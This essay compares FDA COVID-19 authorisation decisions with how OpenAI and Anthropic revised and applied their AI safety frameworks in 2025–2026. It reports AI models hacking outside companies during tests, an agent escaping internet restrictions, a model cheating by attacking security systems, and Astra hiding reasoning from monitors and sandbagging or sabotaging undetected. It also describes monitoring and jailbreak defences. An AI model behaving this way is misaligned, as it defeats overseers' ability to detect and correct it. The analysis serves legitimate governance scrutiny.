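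The March decision was easier to defend than the table may suggest. Patients were dying, no approved treatment existed, and doctors knew the drugs' side effects from treating other diseases and were already prescribing them for COVID-19. The FDA points out that treating sick people may call for a different balance of risks and benefits than vaccinating healthy people.

In its memo revoking the drugs' authorisation on 15 June, the FDA (2020) relied heavily on RECOVERY, a large British trial. Of the 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7 per cent died, compared with 23.5 per cent of the 3,132 given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results made a benefit unlikely. FDA pharmacologists had also rechecked the dosing and concluded that the authorised doses were unlikely to act against the virus, while doses high enough to do so would be too toxic.

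The authorisation produced almost no useful evidence. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, but the government had outcome reports for only 1,763 patients, with no comparison group. Many courses may never have reached a patient, so the share of treated patients whose outcomes were reported is unknown.

After the revocation, White House adviser Peter Navarro pressed Hahn to authorise the drug again. The subcommittee found that an aide of Navarro's drafted a new application for a Detroit hospital system to submit. The FDA rejected it in August. By then the agency could cite a large randomised trial, which it had lacked in March.

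### How far the lesson travels

There was a real argument for moving faster, because more people died each week without a vaccine. The American death toll rose from about 209,000 in early October to more than 280,000 by the advisers' December meeting. But Pfizer announced its first efficacy result only on 9 November, so dropping the two-month criterion might not have produced a vaccine by the election. Vaccines also save lives only if people take them, and a Pew survey found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely do so had fallen from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September. Hahn opposed any change to the guidance partly because he expected press reports of it to reduce confidence further.

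The FDA's legal power was essential because no company could sell a vaccine without its permission. But it had the same power in March, when it authorised hydroxychloroquine, and it could have accepted weaker evidence than its vaccine guidance called for, since the guidance was not binding. The difference in the autumn was that the FDA had set numerical thresholds before anyone knew the trial results, and others had reasons to hold it to them. Nine manufacturers had publicly promised to wait for evidence from large trials, and Johnson & Johnson indicated that it would follow the FDA's advice whatever the White House did.

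The vaccine's 95 per cent effectiveness also spared the FDA its hardest decision, which was what to do about a vaccine that fell just short of the 50 per cent threshold. If the first vaccine had been 45 per cent effective, with a thousand people dying each day, officials would have faced a much stronger case for lowering the threshold, and it is uncertain whether they would have kept it. The agency later dropped the number. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* links to a report that updated guidance asks instead for estimates that are "appropriately justified".

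AI developers lack several of these advantages. The FDA could compare how many people got sick in two groups, but nobody can run a trial that counts the catastrophes a model causes. Developers rely on capability thresholds instead, and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. A developer could still follow the same order, publishing a specific test and pass mark before training a model and showing outsiders the results before releasing it.

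## OpenAI: what happened when a model reached the highest risk level

In December 2023 OpenAI published a safety framework in which it promised not to keep developing a model that stayed at Critical, the highest risk level. In the summer of 2026 a model called Astra reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused part of the work, added safeguards and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. By then a second version of the framework was in force, which required OpenAI to "halt further development" in this situation. The FDA had also set its vaccine criteria before the results came in, but it was judging other companies' products, while OpenAI wrote the rule, tested its own model and decided whether it had complied.

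### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, a model's ability to act, copy itself and do AI research without people. Staff would grade each risk Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades after safeguards were Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were High or lower. For example, OpenAI could release a model graded High in cybersecurity before safeguards if limiting access to trusted users lowered that grade to Medium.

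Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this text on 15 April 2025. The table lists the main changes and the reasons OpenAI gave in the framework or in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | The lower two played no part in the framework's day-to-day operation |
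| Release of a High model | Only if safeguards bring it down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed check |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to other company policies | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| A rival's dangerous release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | A rival can raise risks that OpenAI's safeguards cannot lower |
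| Emergency safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | "Deprioritized" | Continuous attack testing is more durable |
| A Critical model | Develop further only if safeguards bring it down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | Such models need safeguards even before release |

Medium had a practical use in the old framework because it was the limit for release. The 2023 text also described what Medium meant, giving the cybersecurity example of a model that more than doubled the speed of people carrying out key parts of an attack. Version 2 has no comparable description of how much risk may remain after safeguards, so the people deciding must judge what "sufficiently" means.

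OpenAI had a good reason to change the method, though. A capability test on a safeguarded model mostly measures how often the model refuses the questions, not whether a determined attacker could get round the refusals or whether the company would notice and ban the attacker. Under Version 2, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the routes to severe harm, matches each with protections and gives evidence that the protections work. The blogger ailabwatch called the new version "clearly better but underspecified" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In the blogger's view, it had a more sensible structure and gave more weight to the risk of misaligned models inside the company, but did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

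### Persuasion, derived models and rivals

Under the 2023 framework, a model was Critical in persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped persuasion because version 2 of the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI added that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole, and that it would keep its rules on political manipulation and continue investigating influence operations.

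The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing, since the need for a response from society does not excuse the developer. His objection is strong for the Critical level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could surely cause damage on the scale that version 2 requires. The case for dropping the lower levels is better, because an AI system that writes as persuasively as a newspaper columnist would not be catastrophic. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) returned to part of the subject in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements and covers "harmful manipulation".

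Developers often derive new models from old ones by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely). In 2023 OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, and to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Version 2 changed the policy for derived models in a footnote. A model derived from one below the High level now ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

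OpenAI did not give a separate reason for the footnote. Its general explanation was that it now releases improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that can keep up. Repeating months of expert testing for a compressed copy of a harmless model would be wasteful. But the rule calls for more testing only when OpenAI has a reason to suspect a rise in capability, and testing is the usual way to discover one. Boeing's engineers similarly did not re-evaluate MCAS after extending it to low speeds. The footnote matters less for OpenAI's strongest models now, because it does not exempt descendants of a model that has already crossed a High threshold.

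The clause on rivals allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions resemble those of a good waiver, except that OpenAI would both request and grant it. Staying more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards would also require little. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts on Astra in August and September 2026.

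Both versions leave the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, who under version 2 also accepts any residual risk. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them. At NASA, by contrast, a manager who wants to fly with a known risk needs the technical authority's agreement.

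### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing report

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not produced a report the framework required on safeguards against misalignment, where a model causes harm on its own initiative. It argued that this omission also broke California's frontier AI law. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

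Each side can find support in version 2. The requirement is in a table of abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet formally track. The entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". That condition does not mention autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex met it.

But the column is headed "Potential response", and some of its other entries make sense only once the ability has appeared. For instance, the response for autonomous replication is to start tracking the ability formally, which would be pointless for a model that cannot replicate. The framework's description of High cyber risk also includes dangers that arise "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

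The watchdog's reading is still somewhat stronger. Version 2 lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show it is protected against a misaligned model. If that argument belongs in the report, a model's lack of autonomy is a poor reason not to write one. It is unconfirmed whether any regulator acted on the complaint. The dispute showed OpenAI that outsiders would read the framework word by word, six months before a much more important clause applied.

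### Four weeks in August

Under Version 2, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack.

The 2023 definition required exploits "across all software projects" for the first of these. The 2025 edit made the rule stricter for OpenAI by making the Critical level easier to reach, since a model can reach "many" systems well before it reaches all of them. The company did not include this edit in its list of key changes.

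On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It was already tightening security because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The table combines that announcement with two later ones, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

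| Date | Paused or held back | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Research work that OpenAI had moved to more secure systems |
| 7 August | Astra activities that did not yet meet the new controls | Astra activities that did |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run, and "a significant number" of other workloads | Some Astra training and testing, and smaller-scale training |
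| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large training run |
| 1 September | The same smaller runs | OpenAI declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, for most users | Public release as GPT-6 Astra |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI dated the two-week pause from the July incident, not from Astra's test results, so the pause is weak evidence of how the company responded to the Critical threshold. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, not the version that OpenAI released six days later.

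Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training in some circumstances but later removed that commitment. By 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more sceptical, saying of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

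It was also unclear who was doing the work. The 2023 framework had assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to test models, forecast risks and report monthly. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Version 2's section on decision-making does not mention the team, so moving or splitting the team would not by itself break a written rule.

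### How dangerous was Astra?

The best evidence comes from experiments that OpenAI's security experts supervised without steering. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes how staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and the goal of breaking in. Astra, which could run up to 64 helper agents, found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra found flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and raised its own access rights within 12 hours.

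Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, is weaker evidence of its ability. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

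An outside security laboratory, Irregular, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 (38 per cent), while Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results left room to argue that Astra had not reached the highest level. OpenAI has described successful attacks on a browser and an operating system, but the definition requires "many" hardened systems. A company that wanted to avoid the higher classification could have cited Irregular's findings and kept Astra at High. The 2023 wording, "all software projects", would have strengthened that argument. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the cautious classification and accepting the delay and expense.

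### The new safeguards

For its own research, OpenAI cut risky work off from the internet, encrypted saved copies of the model and put new versions through alignment tests before employees could use them. Before the summer, it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It now monitored Astra whenever the model used software tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

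For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other filters can still block a request that the model accepts. Four outside firms tested the model and filters together and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet the test's criteria. OpenAI's own automated attackers found new jailbreaks, and the company added further protections in response.

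OpenAI also restricted who could use the most dangerous abilities. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw under ordinary access, and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers. The restriction hinders some defenders, who write such demonstrations to find out which flaws need fixing first. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

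Astra's behaviour had also improved, at least in tests. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that a model is not shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested.

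The most worrying result concerned monitoring, much of which depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controlled this text better than Sol did and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. In most of these tests, people had instructed the model to hide, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI was relying more heavily on monitoring just as the new model made it less dependable. OpenAI's monitoring of outside users also runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes.

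OpenAI's staff set out the full case in an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the protections were sufficient for release. The public has a long summary of the report, which is a better record than exists for most of the Pentagon's drones. However, the summary does not include the standard the leadership used to judge whether the protections were sufficient.

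### Did OpenAI halt development?

Under version 2, once a model is Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The clause does not define "development" or "specified", or identify who decides whether a standard is good enough.

OpenAI has a reasonable case that it complied. The clause lifts the halt once the company specifies its standards, but does not require it to publish them. In August OpenAI set requirements for isolation, internet access and monitoring, and stopped Astra work that did not meet them. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes to get there".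 Other passages in version 2 require safeguards for Critical models "during development", which implies that development can continue under the right conditions.

OpenAI can also argue that the duty to halt never applied, because it did not classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, when it had already judged the safeguards sufficient. This argument assumes that the duty begins with the classification.

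On the other hand, the clause uses the word "halt" and gives no exceptions. It requires the standard to be in place before work continues, even if that work meets new controls, and version 2 contained detailed security practices only for High models. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. Some Astra training and testing was going on at the time. Unless the company had a complete Critical standard ready on the day it first suspected that Astra was Critical, it was developing the model while still defining that standard.

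The weakest part of OpenAI's defence is its argument about timing. If only a formal classification can trigger the halt, a developer can avoid the halt by classifying the model late. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it classified Astra. Version 2 also calls for extra safeguards when a model is "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, although it does not state that a forecast triggers the halt. Under the 2023 framework, a forecast was enough to stop training until safeguards had brought the risk down.

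OpenAI's actions in August look more like what the 2023 rule described than what the current one does. The 2023 rule gave an example in which staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity. The company stops training the model, adds safeguards, has a qualified outside auditor (if it can find one) confirm that they work, and then resumes training. The rule also expressly allowed "safety-enhancing development" to go on in the meantime.

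Version 2 dropped that exception, which may be the best argument for a partial pause. A complete halt would have stopped the tests that showed what Astra could do and the training that made it less likely to attack forbidden targets. A rule that forbids making a dangerous model safer should be changed. OpenAI sensibly moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first.

OpenAI was entitled to change the clause. On 7 August it could have published an amendment of a few lines, or a waiver that named the clause, explained why some work had to continue, listed the conditions and set an end date. Instead it described what it was doing as applying the framework. On balance, the critics' reading fits the wording better, because the clause called for a halt and OpenAI only slowed development and moved it behind better protections. OpenAI came closer to meeting the clause's purpose,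 since it added substantial safeguards before it released the model.

### The standard that has not appeared

In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not promise to. It had not done so when Astra reached that level under the April 2025 text. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way.

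OpenAI continued to hold back work after Astra's release. In late September it paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Days later it cancelled the release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This bar was for behaviour rather than capability, and version 2 contains no pass mark for it. OpenAI enforced this unwritten threshold although doing so set back its own work, and it did so within a month of stretching a threshold it had put in writing.

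In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI described several new practices. Its staff now write safety cases, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and then to the public, and frontier training takes place without live internet access. These practices could form much of a Critical standard. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework, or a written standard for Critical models, by early December 2026. Without one, outsiders cannot tell which of these practices OpenAI must follow for its next Critical model.

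## Anthropic: removing the commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first AI safety framework and promised in it to stop training and releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. OpenAI kept its clause on halting development and interpreted it loosely once Astra made it relevant, whereas Anthropic changed its policy before its promise became relevant and published its reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, but by then the policy no longer required it to stop.

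### AI Safety Levels

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make biological weapons. ASL-3's deployment rules relied mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Its security rules protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

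Anthropic would have to wait if a model was about to need the next level of safeguards before they were ready. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards whenever a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

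Version 2.0, in October 2024, also relaxed the testing rules. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped a required sixfold margin between a tested model and the next threshold. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had already missed both requirements. Its latest evaluations were only three days late, but it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. That was a good reason to change the rule, but if the company had issued a waiver at the time, outsiders would have known that it was working without the margin.

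### The insiders that level 3 left out

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Later that month Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

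The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the reasons. For biological weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single method of defeating the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. For AI that automates research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not require theft.

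These reasons address the hazard, but the first has a gap, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it, and the public does not know whether the company could have met the earlier version.

Anthropic had already dropped another commitment by then. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests to detect when a model was approaching it, by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 without those tests. The changelog shows that Anthropic removed the commitment in March 2025, saying that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. The summary of that version on its website did not mention the removal.

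### Version 3.0: plans and recommendations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
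| Helps expert-backed teams make novel weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Has the access and ability to commit high-stakes sabotage | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
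| Automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that covers powerful states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The pause commitment has no direct replacement in Anthropic's own plan. The company expects to meet the industry standard for basic weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk. The stronger security recommended for novel weapons roughly matches Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, a level meant to stop governments from stealing a model. Anthropic had committed to this security in its previous policy.

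An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic would still delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to adopt it too, but need not delay.

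These clauses do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic wrote the new policy with that situation in mind, and a required delay would hurt the company most in such a race.

Two other changes got less attention. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. They suggest that Anthropic may have judged these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Those incidents were not catastrophes, but they make the missing explanation more important.

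The other change raised the threshold for automated research. Version 2.2 had two thresholds, the lower of which was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

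### The Roadmap

Version 3.0 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and will grade its own progress, but they are not hard commitments. The company says it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals simply because it cannot meet them.

The results so far are encouraging, though some goals were easy to meet. One was only to launch planned security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April 2026, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A more demanding goal was to find ways round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October,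 almost three months early. A public goal with a date and a defined comparison is much easier to check than a promise of "adequate" safeguards.

### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarifies the automated research threshold and states that Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it | Mostly neutral |
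| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefines the research threshold, limits who sees full Risk Reports and requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

Version 3.3 lowered one part of the novel weapons threshold and raised another. The threshold used to cover weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and now covers those that could cause comparable damage. But the model must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, while before it only had to help a team significantly.

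The research threshold changed most. Under version 3.4, a company's models can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They can also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

Anthropic gives an example of what "twice the rate" means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Progress at twice that rate would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on computing power and other things.

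The July revision also settled a disputed case by ruling that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools only keep progress at its old rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady rate is not evidence of that. The reason is sound, although the change made the threshold harder to reach as the company approached it. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against the suspicion that it changed the definition to avoid doing so.

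### Risk Reports and who signs them

The pause commitment required Anthropic to keep risk acceptable or stop. Anthropic now has to explain its decision to go ahead in a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and any internal models that may pose significantly greater risks. Each report must describe how a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

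This resembles the five-part acceptance record for the fuel pump in the first section. The conditions are the safeguards described in the report, which Anthropic must either maintain or disclose changes to. The next report serves as a kind of expiry date. The signatories are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They send their decision to the board and the Trust, which must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

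The signatures are the weak part of this record because both signatories work for the company that profits from going ahead, and the officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. The Trust provides some independence, but thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as Model 2. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low. It gives the same rating to the risk of severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and to the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model.

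The worst case is a model that is severely misaligned in everything it does without anyone knowing. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely", but thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the model not being misaligned. Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence that it isn't: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately used bad training processes, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.

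As with the fuel pump's seals and alarm, much depends on whether these sources fail independently. For example, if each of the four would miss a badly misaligned model half the time, and their failures were independent, all four would miss it one time in 16. If they all failed whenever the model recognised that it was being watched, all four would still miss it half the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

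The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model can catch errors that tired employees miss, but it cannot independently check whether models like it are trustworthy. The Responsible Scaling Policy warns that, at higher capability levels, AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever the Trust requests one, though that review may be private. It must also arrange one if the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Company leaders or the Trust decide whether it does. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that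 the risk was low. METR's view supports the conclusion, but its questions about the methodology mean that Anthropic's own argument may not be the best reason to believe it.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also said employees would act as a check, because many would see the full report and could object if the public version hid too much. Since July, it has had to show the full text to only 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company.

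### The threshold crossed in November

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach the research threshold, based on its expectations for future models. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company was also considering an update to the policy to keep humans in charge of frontier development. Three days later METR published an investigation based on access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

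Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By 10 November, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "has met" the threshold, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

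Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, use the exception for rivals, or stop. Under version 3.4, it had to carry out its security, logging and testing plans. Its models now counted as highly capable, so a heavily redacted Risk Report would need an outside reviewer. This could soon matter because Anthropic had redacted much of METR's report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

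The appendix on competitors also became relevant, since two of its three clauses depend on someone having a highly capable model. But the appendix would require Anthropic to wait only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close behind, and OpenAI had released Astra two months earlier.

### Can one company limit itself?

Anthropic defends the February change by arguing that the danger depends on every developer. If one pauses while others continue, it says, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do leading safety research or influence the rest. In June 2026 the company added that a pause by a single developer would mainly change which one led, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026).

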